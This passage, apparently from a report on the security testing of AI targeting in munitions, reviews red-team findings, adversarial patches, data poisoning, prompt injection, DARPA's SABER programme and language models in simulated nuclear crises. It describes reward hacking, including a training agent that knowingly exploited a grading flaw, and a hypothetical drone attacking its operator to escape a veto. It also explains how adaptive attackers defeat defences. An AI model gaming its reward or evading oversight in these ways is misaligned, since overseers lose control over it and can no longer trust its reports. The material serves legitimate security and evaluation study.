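Some programme officials told GAO that penetration tests were unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency disagreed, arguing that an enemy has no deadline and may have a much larger budget, so the extra information and access help testers imitate a capable attacker in the short time they have. This argument is sound for a munition that the enemy can pick up and take apart.

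The report lists each weakness, how the team exploited it and how that affected the mission. The programme office then repairs the weaknesses. This can take longer in a weapon than in an office computer because changing one part may disrupt another. One programme was supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but needed months to test a patch fully. At the retest, the team repeats its earlier attacks. If a repair involved retraining the recogniser, other testers also have to repeat the behaviour tests.

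### What an AI component adds to the list

The National Academies recommend that ordinary cybersecurity tests also include attacks on the AI component's integrity, confidentiality and availability. This adds at least five things to the scope of the munition's tests. The "weights" in the table are the numbers in the model file.

| What to protect | What an attacker could gain | What testers have to check |
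|---|---|---|
| Training data | Errors in the model before delivery, or knowledge of what it has never seen | Who can change pictures and labels, and whether changes leave a record |
| Model weights | A munition that mislabels vehicles, or a copy of the model to study | Who can read or replace the file, and whether the munition rejects an altered one |
| Update channel | A false update in every munition at once | Whether the munition accepts updates only from an authorised source, and refuses old versions with known faults |
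| Third-party models | Hidden faults or malicious code that the developer imports unknowingly | Where the model came from, who changed it, and what happens when software opens the file |
| The computer aboard | The model, keys and software of a munition that failed to explode | What a laboratory could extract, given months |

Third-party models deserve attention because developers usually start from a model that someone else trained on general images and adapt it to recognise military vehicles. A fault in the original model may survive the adaptation, and a red team that only tries to break into the finished munition will not find it.

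The National Academies do not expect testers to cover every breach, or every trigger that an attacker could hide in a model. They recommend several layers of defence, including a monitor that tracks the AI's performance in use. Testers can check the monitor by loading a recogniser that fails on a trigger they have chosen, showing it the trigger, and seeing whether the monitor raises the alarm. As with weaknesses planted for a red team, a successful test shows only that the monitor can detect faults of that kind.

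### A munition in the enemy's hands

An enemy with a stolen copy of the recognition model can test paint patterns on a computer to find ones that stop the munition from recognising its launchers. It can keep the patterns that lower the model's score for "launcher", and the munition's owner sees none of the attempts. Without the copy, the enemy could experiment in the field, but it might lose a launcher each time a pattern failed. The enemy would still have to check that a pattern found on the computer works in real light and at real distances, but it would start with good candidates.

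An attacker without the model file can still learn about the model by sending it many inputs and studying its outputs. The National Academies warn that this can expose training data and help the attacker prepare deceptive inputs. An operator can limit the number of queries to a model on a server, but this does not work once the enemy has its own copy.

Anti-tamper measures are meant to stop or slow anyone who has the weapon and tries to read, copy or alter what is inside. A munition might store its model in encrypted form, keep the key in a chip that resists inspection, and erase the key if someone opens the casing. But the munition must decrypt the model to use it, so it carries everything needed to do so. Erasing the key may take electrical power, which a crashed munition may no longer have, and the owner's technicians also need a way to open the casing without erasing the key.

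Anti-tamper measures might delay an enemy from getting a readable copy of a weapon's model. Suppose each munition has an independent 2% chance of landing intact enough for the enemy to recover. After 100 launches, the chance that the enemy has at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If anti-tamper measures protect the model in nine recoveries out of ten, the chance that the enemy has a readable copy is about 18% after 100 launches and about 87% after 1,000. The real chance could be higher, because an enemy that learns to defeat the protection once can probably do it again.

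All munitions of one version carry the same model, so one readable copy exposes the recogniser in all of them. To alter the other munitions, an enemy would also need access to them, or to both the update channel and the secret used to authenticate updates. Unlike the model, that secret does not have to be stored in the munition.

An adversarial assessment gives credit for protecting a system, detecting intruders and recovering from attacks. No crew is monitoring a captured munition to detect an intrusion or recover from it, so a security test can measure only protection. The test is whether skilled people with the hardware in a laboratory can read the model.

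### The 2018 review of American weapons

GAO's 2018 review remains a detailed public account of what happened when testers attacked American weapons. Its auditors read cybersecurity assessments of selected weapons that the military had tested between 2012 and 2017. They also interviewed officials, including staff from nine major programmes chosen to cover every service. The sample was not random, and GAO withheld the weapons' names and details of their weaknesses. The review covered conventional software, and GAO did not identify any of the weapons as autonomous.

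Nearly all major programmes operationally tested in those years had weaknesses that could have stopped a mission. A two-person team gained initial access to a weapon in an hour and full control in a day. Another team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A third took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time.

The testers mostly used basic methods. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with the default passwords unchanged, so the testers looked them up on the internet. One system didn't encrypt its internal messages, which let an ordinary user read an administrator's username and password. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, although a test official cautioned that such times mean little because a determined enemy could spend months trying.

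GAO gives examples of attacks that went unnoticed but no overall rate. One team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected. Some systems raised warnings, but in one case the warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. Similarly, a crew used to a recogniser's mistakes in snow may blame the weather for mistakes caused by an intruder's changes.

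Programmes also did not always fix the weaknesses that tests found. In one assessment, the programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier test, and the test team used the others to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but that it had not been applied because of a contractor's error.

The tests probably understated the problem. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system it tested. Testers looked for the easiest way in and tended to imitate attackers with low to moderate capability. They did not examine counterfeit parts and sometimes could not test contractors' networks. But the programmes were still in development and could fix weaknesses before the weapons entered service, so the results do not show how many weapons in service had the same flaws.

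### Operational tests since then

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees these tests and reports to Congress. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, four not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine fiscal years, it had judged 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable.

The rise to 50% is weak evidence of progress. If the true share had stayed at 30%, a group of 12 would still include six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. The office also assesses different systems each year, and its verdicts cover physical threats as well as cyberattacks.

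The office still lists as a shortcoming that some networks and subsystems are off-limits to cyber testers. It recommends assessing supply chains and the facilities that produce a weapon's software, and continuing to collect cyber data after the weapon is fielded. Both would help with an AI component, whose weaknesses may arise long before anyone installs it in a munition.

GAO also warned that attackers could get into weapons with no internet connection through radio and radar receivers, a route that programme officials tended to overlook in 2018. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks by radio had critically disrupted missions.

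Individual results are harder to judge from public documents. The Air Force completed two adversarial assessments of the KC-46A tanker in December 2024, more than five years after the aircraft's operational testing began. It also ran cooperative and adversarial tests on the MH-139A helicopter, but DOT&E planned to publish its assessment of the helicopter's survivability in a classified report. Neither aircraft is an autonomous weapon. Older reports are also harder to access because DOT&E removed its links to 25 years of them, according to the watchdog group POGO.

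The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* lists developmental cyber tests as mandatory for all the department's systems, including prototypes. However, GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 limit the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight of operational tests, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

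### US security rules for AI components

In July 2025, DoD (2025) published a guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems. It pairs known attacks on AI at each stage, from design to disposal, with protective measures. It is guidance, and each organisation may decide how much risk to accept. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though their owners are supposed to use it in annual reviews and, where feasible, in upgrades. The guide leaves expectations for the AI's performance to other documents, so the munition's owner could follow it completely without learning how well the recogniser performs in snow.

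The guide adapts the Risk Management Framework, a procedure in which an official authorises a system after weighing its security risks. Ten weeks later, the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the Construct replaces the older framework and has five phases, starting with design. Executive Gov lists its ten tenets, which include continuous monitoring, cyber survivability and cybersecurity assessments, but none mentions AI. Continuous monitoring is also better suited to a server than to a munition that is stored for years and flown once.

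Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and model extraction (reconstructing a model from its answers). It must also cover "serialization attacks", in which a saved model file carries malicious code. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention physical patterns such as the painted launcher, so these may get less attention than attacks on files and networks.

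The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for the AI that the department buys, with requirements for contractors. The framework covers theft, tampering and data poisoning, and protects model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate models. Protecting the evaluation software is sensible because an enemy who knows the tests may learn which weaknesses they miss. The framework must match protection to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, and give priority to the most capable AI systems. A small recognition model in a cheap munition might rank low on capability, although its theft could make a whole stock of weapons ineffective.

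The section 1512 policy and an update to Congress on section 1513 were both due in mid-June 2026. Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework itself. A review of existing security practices was due on 31 August. In early August, a Washington Examiner commentary, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the review as still to come. It also reported that on 13 July the Pentagon had suspended the second phase of its programme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. The suspension could slow the AI framework, because Congress had told the Pentagon to build on that programme where feasible.

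Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires developers to treat AI-generated code as unverified and to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records would help investigators trace a fault, but most of the reported provisions concern AI that writes software, and a recogniser inside a weapon needs other checks.

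Other measures are voluntary or only proposed. According to Mondaq, a June 2026 national security memorandum directs the Pentagon and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies that include joint red-team exercises. A House Armed Services Committee text for fiscal 2027 lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### After a clean penetration test

If a capable red team cannot break into the laptop, forge an update or read the model from a munition on a bench, and each munition confirms before take-off that its model file is the one the factory approved, the military has good evidence that attackers like those the team imitated would have trouble altering or stealing the recogniser. A model that nobody has tampered with can still choose the wrong target, as it does with the tractors in snow.

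A reliable check of the model file is still useful after a mistaken strike. If the munition's records survive and show that it ran the approved model, investigators can largely rule out a swapped file and examine the training data, the weather and what was in front of the camera.

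## Experiments that deceive or poison the AI model

A munition can run the exact model file its manufacturer approved and still label a painted launcher as a tractor. Researchers have deliberately caused such errors for more than a decade, mostly by editing digital images. Far fewer have tested a printed pattern on a vehicle filmed from above.

### Why a small change can flip a label

Suppose a simple classifier labels a picture "launcher" or "tractor". It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs "launcher" if the sum is above zero. The picture has 64 by 64 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05.

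An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which a person would hardly notice. If the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each change lowers the sum by 0.0005, and all 4,096 changes together lower it by about 2. If the attacker brightens and darkens pixels at random instead, most of the changes cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.03. A launcher with a sum of 1 would therefore lose its label under the chosen changes but not under the random ones. Similarly, a recogniser that works well with a dirty lens may fail on a pattern designed to fool it.

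A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but for pictures very close to a given one it behaves roughly like one. Anyone who has its parameters can calculate the weights that apply there. The standard formula for the worst case is:

max L(f(x + δ), y), over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, f is the network and δ is the change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct one. The expression ‖δ‖∞ means the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the limit on it, which was 0.01 in the example. With a patch, the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only inside a small area.

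For a large network, attackers usually cannot find the exact maximum, so they improve a change step by step and keep the best one they find. As with a red team's attempts, a failed search does not show that a better search would also fail.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

In a digital attack, someone alters the picture after the camera has taken it. To do this to the munition, an enemy would have to get into the feed between the camera and the recogniser, which ordinary cybersecurity can prevent. A physical attack changes the scene instead, for example by adding a printed pattern. The enemy cannot directly control individual pixels, because the printer, light, distance and camera all alter the pattern before it reaches the recogniser.

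Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured some of these losses for decals on vehicle roofs. They printed a chart of 216 colours, which came out about 46% less vivid than requested. At the height they assumed, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so a decal two metres wide would appear only about 36 pixels across, and finer detail would blur away. The decal also had to fit on one flat panel, because a pattern that spans a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed can be simulated but not applied to a real truck.

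Attackers optimise a pattern over many simulated views so that it works fairly well on average across changing light and angles, instead of perfectly on one picture. This does not help against a second kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, which responds to heat. Two colours of paint may look alike to it, so an enemy would need a pattern that changes the vehicle's appearance to both ordinary and thermal cameras.

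### Patterns on and around vehicles

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, a widely used detector they adapted to find cars from above. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Their main accuracy measure, mean average precision, combines how many cars the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Without a patch, the detector scored 56%. An optimised patch on the roof cut this to 6%, strips around three sides of the car to 7%, and strips along two sides to 11%.

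Woo and Lee also tried random patches, which reduced the score to 20%, 27% and 40% in the same positions. A random patch on the roof therefore accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost there. Simulated weather such as snow, rain and fog, with no patch, lowered the score from 56% to 34%.

These results were digital. In the physical tests, cameras filmed three cars carrying printed patches from a height of about 40 metres, and from a drone at about 60 metres. At 40 metres, roof patches cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its level without a patch, and strips around the car cut it to between 43% and 75%. At 60 metres, roof patches cut it to 21% in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in sunlight. The strips did worse than the roof patches outdoors, although they had reduced confidence the most in the digital tests, by 86%.

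A fall in confidence does not always cause a detector to miss a vehicle. If confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.3, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses the car, but one with a threshold of 0.25 still reports it. The 7,351 frames also provide much less evidence than a reader might expect, because at 25 frames a second they amount to less than five minutes of film. The caption to the physical results credits an earlier study, so the footage may be several years older than the paper.

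Shrestha and colleagues made a stricter comparison, testing each optimised decal against an ordinary printed design of the same size. They rendered 2,534 views of three vehicles in a simulated city, from heights of 19 to 63 metres. They had full access to two of the eleven models they attacked, and the decals had to transfer to the other nine. The table gives some of their results for a decal in printable colours. It counts only vehicles that the model had found without a decal.

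| Model | Output | Lost with an ordinary decal | Lost with the optimised decal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | A label for each pixel | 17.3% | 76.8% |
| SegFormer-B0 (full access) | A label for each pixel | 0.1% | 12.7% |
| SegFormer-B2 | A label for each pixel | 0% | 1.7% |
| RetinaNet (full access) | A box around each vehicle | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | A box around each vehicle | 1.1% | 2.9% |
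| YOLOv8n | A box around each vehicle | 3.7% | 4.1% |

The decal had little effect on the models that draw boxes, which are the most similar to the munition's recogniser. Even with colours that no printer could reproduce, it lowered their scores by at most 2.6 percentage points more than the ordinary decal did. It lowered the score of DeepLabv3-R101 the most, although Shrestha and colleagues had not used that model's parameters to design the decal. An enemy's pattern may therefore fail on the munition even if it works on a similar model, but keeping the munition's recogniser secret may not stop a pattern from working.

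The decals even helped the models recognise one vehicle, a box truck. The models tended to miss much of its plain roof, and any object on the roof, including a grey square, made them mark more of the truck as a vehicle.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed decals, stuck them on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from a scaled-down distance. No decal worked. They report an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate, which corresponds to 21 trials at 95% confidence. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, just below that limit, so the test could not rule out the prediction. If the true success rate were 12.1%, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time.

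Earlier physical tests had mixed results. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Du and colleagues put patches on and near real cars and found that the attack transferred. Hartnett and colleagues found that attacks on overhead detectors were much harder than earlier work had suggested, and that the real threat might be smaller.

Camouflage over a whole vehicle may work better than a decal because it stays in view as the camera moves, whereas a roof decal does not. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a pattern that its designers optimised in a driving simulator and applied to a 1:18 scale model. The pattern succeeded in 66% to 73% of tests against three groups of AI models, at various angles and distances. The success rate was lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes to differences between the simulated and real scenes. Tests on scale models also omit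 some of the difficulty, because haze and aircraft vibration do not scale down with the vehicle.

These experiments use different measures of success, so nobody can combine their results into one failure rate for the munition under attack. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, lists the lack of standard evaluations among the field's persistent problems. The decals and patches were also meant to hide vehicles, so a military worried about missing launchers has good reason to test the munition against painted ones. These experiments provide much less evidence about whether an enemy could paint a bus so that the munition attacks it, because the enemy would have to make the AI produce one particular wrong label instead of just suppressing the right one.

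### How many poisoned documents are enough

An enemy who tampers with the training data does not need to be near the munition when it fails. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much data such an attacker has to control. Many people had assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share of the total, so a developer who trained on twenty times as much text would force the attacker to plant twenty times as many documents.

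The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added documents to this text that linked the trigger word "sudo" to gibberish. They counted the attack as a success if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it. The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

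ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that 250 documents are enough to poison a language model "of any size". The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than today's leading ones, so the experiment does not support that claim. It does show that, within the range tested, adding clean data did not make the poisoning less effective.

The study also did not involve a weapon or an image recogniser. Gibberish is easy to notice, whereas an enemy would want the munition's recogniser to seem normal but mislabel one kind of vehicle. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, while a real attacker would first have to get them past whoever collects and filters it. Slipping poisoned data through is easier on the open internet than in a military's own collection of pictures. But a military may have only a few thousand pictures of a rare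 launcher, and 250 poisoned ones would be a large share of them.

Such attempts also occur outside the laboratory. ExecutiveGov describes the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that, according to a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, tried to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. These citations are weaker evidence of poisoning than they may appear, because many chatbots search the web while answering and can cite pages that were never in their training data.

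### Planted instructions

Prompt injection doesn't require access to training data. It can work because a model receives its instructions and the text it processes in the same form. In experiments that ExecutiveGov summarises, researchers used hidden instructions to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account. Others used the same kind of attack to take over a smart home system.

In both cases, the damage depended on what the model could access. The experiments do not show how often a headquarters agent with authority over drones would follow a planted instruction.

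### Defences and what they cost

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly searches for the small change to each picture that most misleads the model, then trains the model to label the changed picture correctly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues tried this on a standard set of small pictures. Accuracy under attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, while accuracy on unchanged pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

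The eight-point loss means that the model's error rate on ordinary pictures more than doubled, from 4.8% to 12.7%. With these figures, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 16% of encounters involve an attack. The enemy decides how often to attack, so records of past attacks cannot show whether future attacks will exceed that share. Training on faint changes to every pixel also does not prepare a model for a bold pattern on a roof.

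Randomised smoothing, the noise-based method that gives guarantees within a set limit, also reduces accuracy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guaranteed the correct answer for 49% of pictures in a large standard collection. Their smoothed model was right on 67% of ordinary pictures, compared with about 76% for a typical model of that type.

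A developer can instead clean the picture before the recogniser processes it, for example by blurring it or reducing the number of colours. This may destroy a fine pattern, but a distant launcher may be only 30 pixels long, and blurring will also remove part of the outline that distinguishes it from a tractor.

Monitors also reduce accuracy by raising false alarms. Suppose that one encounter in 100 involves an attack on the AI model, and that a monitor catches 90% of these attacks but also raises an alarm in 2% of ordinary encounters. In 10,000 encounters, it will raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. If the munition breaks off its strike whenever the alarm sounds, most of the strikes it abandons will have been legitimate.

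An alarm may also leave it unclear whether the cause was deliberate, such as paint, or natural, such as snow. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a September 2026 study for the UK Foreign Office, worked through five scenarios and found that the difficulty of telling an ordinary malfunction from a deliberate attack creates opportunities for miscalculation between states.

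A second sensor makes the weapon harder to deceive, but the designer has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose the camera recognises 95% of launchers and the thermal sensor 90%. If the munition attacks only when both report a launcher, and their errors are independent, it will recognise 85.5% of launchers. But it should also attack fewer wrong vehicles, which may be a good trade-off for a weapon with no operator to confirm the target.

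### Why defences fail against attackers who adapt

Designers often test a defence with adversarial inputs made for an undefended model. The defence only has to disrupt these fixed inputs. An adaptive attacker makes new inputs against the defended model.

A defence can round the brightness of every pixel before the network processes the picture. A tiny change to one pixel then usually has no effect, so an attacker searching step by step can no longer tell which direction to take. The defence seems to work, but the network has the same weaknesses as before. An attacker who knows about the rounding can make the search work again by using a smooth approximation of the rounding during the search.

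In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found this problem in seven of the nine defences they examined from one leading conference. The seven worked by obstructing the attacker's search, and the researchers defeated six of them completely and one partly. Defences for language models have a similar history. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

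Adaptive tests normally give the attacker full knowledge of the defence. An enemy could get that knowledge from a captured munition but might otherwise lack it. For a model that stays behind a military network, a defence that stops only ready-made attacks may still be worth having if it reduces accuracy only slightly. But the owner should describe it as protection against those attacks, not as general robustness.

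In 2019, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It funded theory, defences against broad classes of attack rather than single attacks, and public tools for testing those defences. GARD has ended, and DARPA's later programme focuses on attack.

### SABER and the move to field tests

DARPA's *SABER* programme page says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown" because researchers have tested attacks mostly in simulations or under close control. The programme's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks can achieve, and says it is an open question whether attacks reach that limit in practice.

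The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability compared with cyber risks, although interference may have greater consequences. This conclusion fits tampering with a model file better than painting a launcher to deceive the model, which doesn't require access to a computer.

SABER is to build a red team to attack two existing systems. One is an autonomous ground vehicle that has to cross terrain to reach a goal, and the team will try to reduce its average speed. A prospective bidder identified the vehicle as one from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. The other is a drone with rotors, and the team will try to make it fail reconnaissance or strike missions.

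The solicitation expects the ground vehicle to have optical and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, also lists a vegetation index. The drone has an optical camera and possibly a thermal one. Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, notes that a ground vehicle follows predictable paths, so the team can more easily choose where to place a pattern for it than for a drone, which can approach from any direction.

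The red team may combine printed or manufactured objects, adversarial inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare (using radio or other emissions to disturb sensors). According to Bastian, no earlier work had combined all four. DARPA gives the example of using a cyberattack to extract a model's parameters, which then help the team design a better attack on its inputs. In another example, an intruder poisons the retraining data so that the model performs poorly in one environment but still does well on test ranges, so the owner's trials of a munition could miss the fault.

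The attack must work through the AI. Taking over the ground vehicle's steering directly is out of scope, because that would be an ordinary cyberattack. According to the solicitation, the team will receive no passwords or model parameters in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, states that the agency will also compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. This comparison could be especially useful because most laboratory evidence comes from attackers with full knowledge.

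SABER lasts 24 months. The first four are for preparation, months 5 to 13 for the ground vehicle exercise, months 14 to 22 for the drone exercise, and the last two for writing up the methods and lessons. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week. In the first experiment, the team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline for the later ones.

DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

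Effectiveness = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, on scales from zero to one, and the three weights θ add up to one. The target is a 40% improvement on the baseline by the fourth experiment, but the team could reach it without doing any more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, P is 0.9, and T and C are both 0.8, which gives a score of 1.2. If only T and C change, both falling to 0.44, the score rises by 40%, to about 1.68, but the vehicle still travels at 90% of its normal speed. Readers will therefore need the value of P as well as the score.

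DARPA originally planned to start the program in November 2025. Notices in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) and on BidPulsar give 1 February 2026 as the date of the awards to BAE Systems ($3.9 million) and Lockheed Martin ($4.7 million). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If SABER's 24 months began in February, the ground vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

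No SABER results were public by early October 2026. They may remain unpublished, because the exercises require secret clearances and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. The programme excludes generative models and the development of defences, so even a full set of results would not show how a headquarters agent responds to planted instructions, or how much accuracy the ground vehicle would lose if its developers made it harder to fool.

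## Laboratory tests of AI behaviour with no attacker

Researchers can also give an AI model a task, without tampering with its inputs, and record what it does. Most published experiments of this kind use game-playing programs or language models, so they are more informative about the munition's search controller or a headquarters agent than about the recogniser.

### Scoring points without doing the task

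In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game awards points for hitting targets, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still uses this example to illustrate reward hacking.

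The munition's circling controller has the same fault. Anyone who watched a single race would see the problem at once.

Watching a system's behaviour works less well when the watchers' judgments also determine its reward. Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017), in *Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped the judges see depth. If officers graded the munition's controller from the video it sends back, training could similarly favour flights that merely look good on video.

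Language models that developers train by reward also find shortcuts. According to OpenAI, most are simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website, but they have become more complex as models have improved. One agent had to recreate a software package. It used a previously unknown flaw in the testing interface to reach the original package, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. The agent had noted a possible "grading integrity issue" in its written reasoning before it went ahead.

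### The drone that turned on its operator

The best-known story of reward hacking in a weapon describes an event that never happened. On 1 June 2023, the *Guardian* reported that an AI-controlled drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The source was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Hamilton said the drone earned points for destroying enemy air defences and its operator could veto an attack, so it killed the operator. After it was told not to kill the operator, he said, it destroyed the control tower that the operator could use to override it.

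An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had been describing a thought experiment. Wood (2023) recounts in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that the retraction came a day later, after news outlets around the world had repeated the story.

The story therefore provides no data on how often a drone would do this. Hamilton maintained that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realize that this is a plausible outcome", and the logic is reasonable. A drone rewarded only for destroying targets has no reason to spare an operator who stops it from destroying them, and a penalty for killing the operator rules out only one way of getting around the veto. But a drone that learns by trial and error can discover such a method only if the simulation allows it. To learn to kill the operator, the drone would need a simulation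 that included him as something it could hit, and hitting him would have to end the veto.

Wood argues that even a real simulation of this kind would have been a success for testing, because tests are meant to find such behaviour before anyone fields the weapon. If every discovered fault brings calls to cancel the programme, developers will learn to hide faults. His example is six F-22 fighters whose computers crashed as they crossed the international date line in 2007. A manufacturer afraid of bad publicity might have kept the aircraft away from the line instead of correcting the software. This is a good argument for tolerating failures in a simulator, provided that someone outside the programme can see them and check the repairs.

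### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Some researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. Each then declared an intention publicly and chose an action without seeing the other's choice.

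The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 76% of games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lower step that the accident rule raised to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing.

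Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of its open-ended games. Against the other models, it won 75% of its games with a deadline and none of its open-ended games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

An obvious objection is that the models were playing a game. People also launch missiles in board games, and nobody treats this as a forecast of what they would do in office. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and rules for winning, and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The prompts also encouraged dramatic choices. One included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and the model's output cited that instruction as the reason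 to press its advantage.

A second study shows how much the set-up matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts and put each one to eight models five times, which gave 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force.

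The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because the first figure is a rate per choice and the second is a rate per game. Payne's games involved about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest must come from other differences, such as the models, the available options, an opponent that strikes back and the goal of winning.

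Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often changed its answer when given the same prompt again. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Recommendations also varied with the acting country. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear options was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, since a quarter of a sample of responses for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

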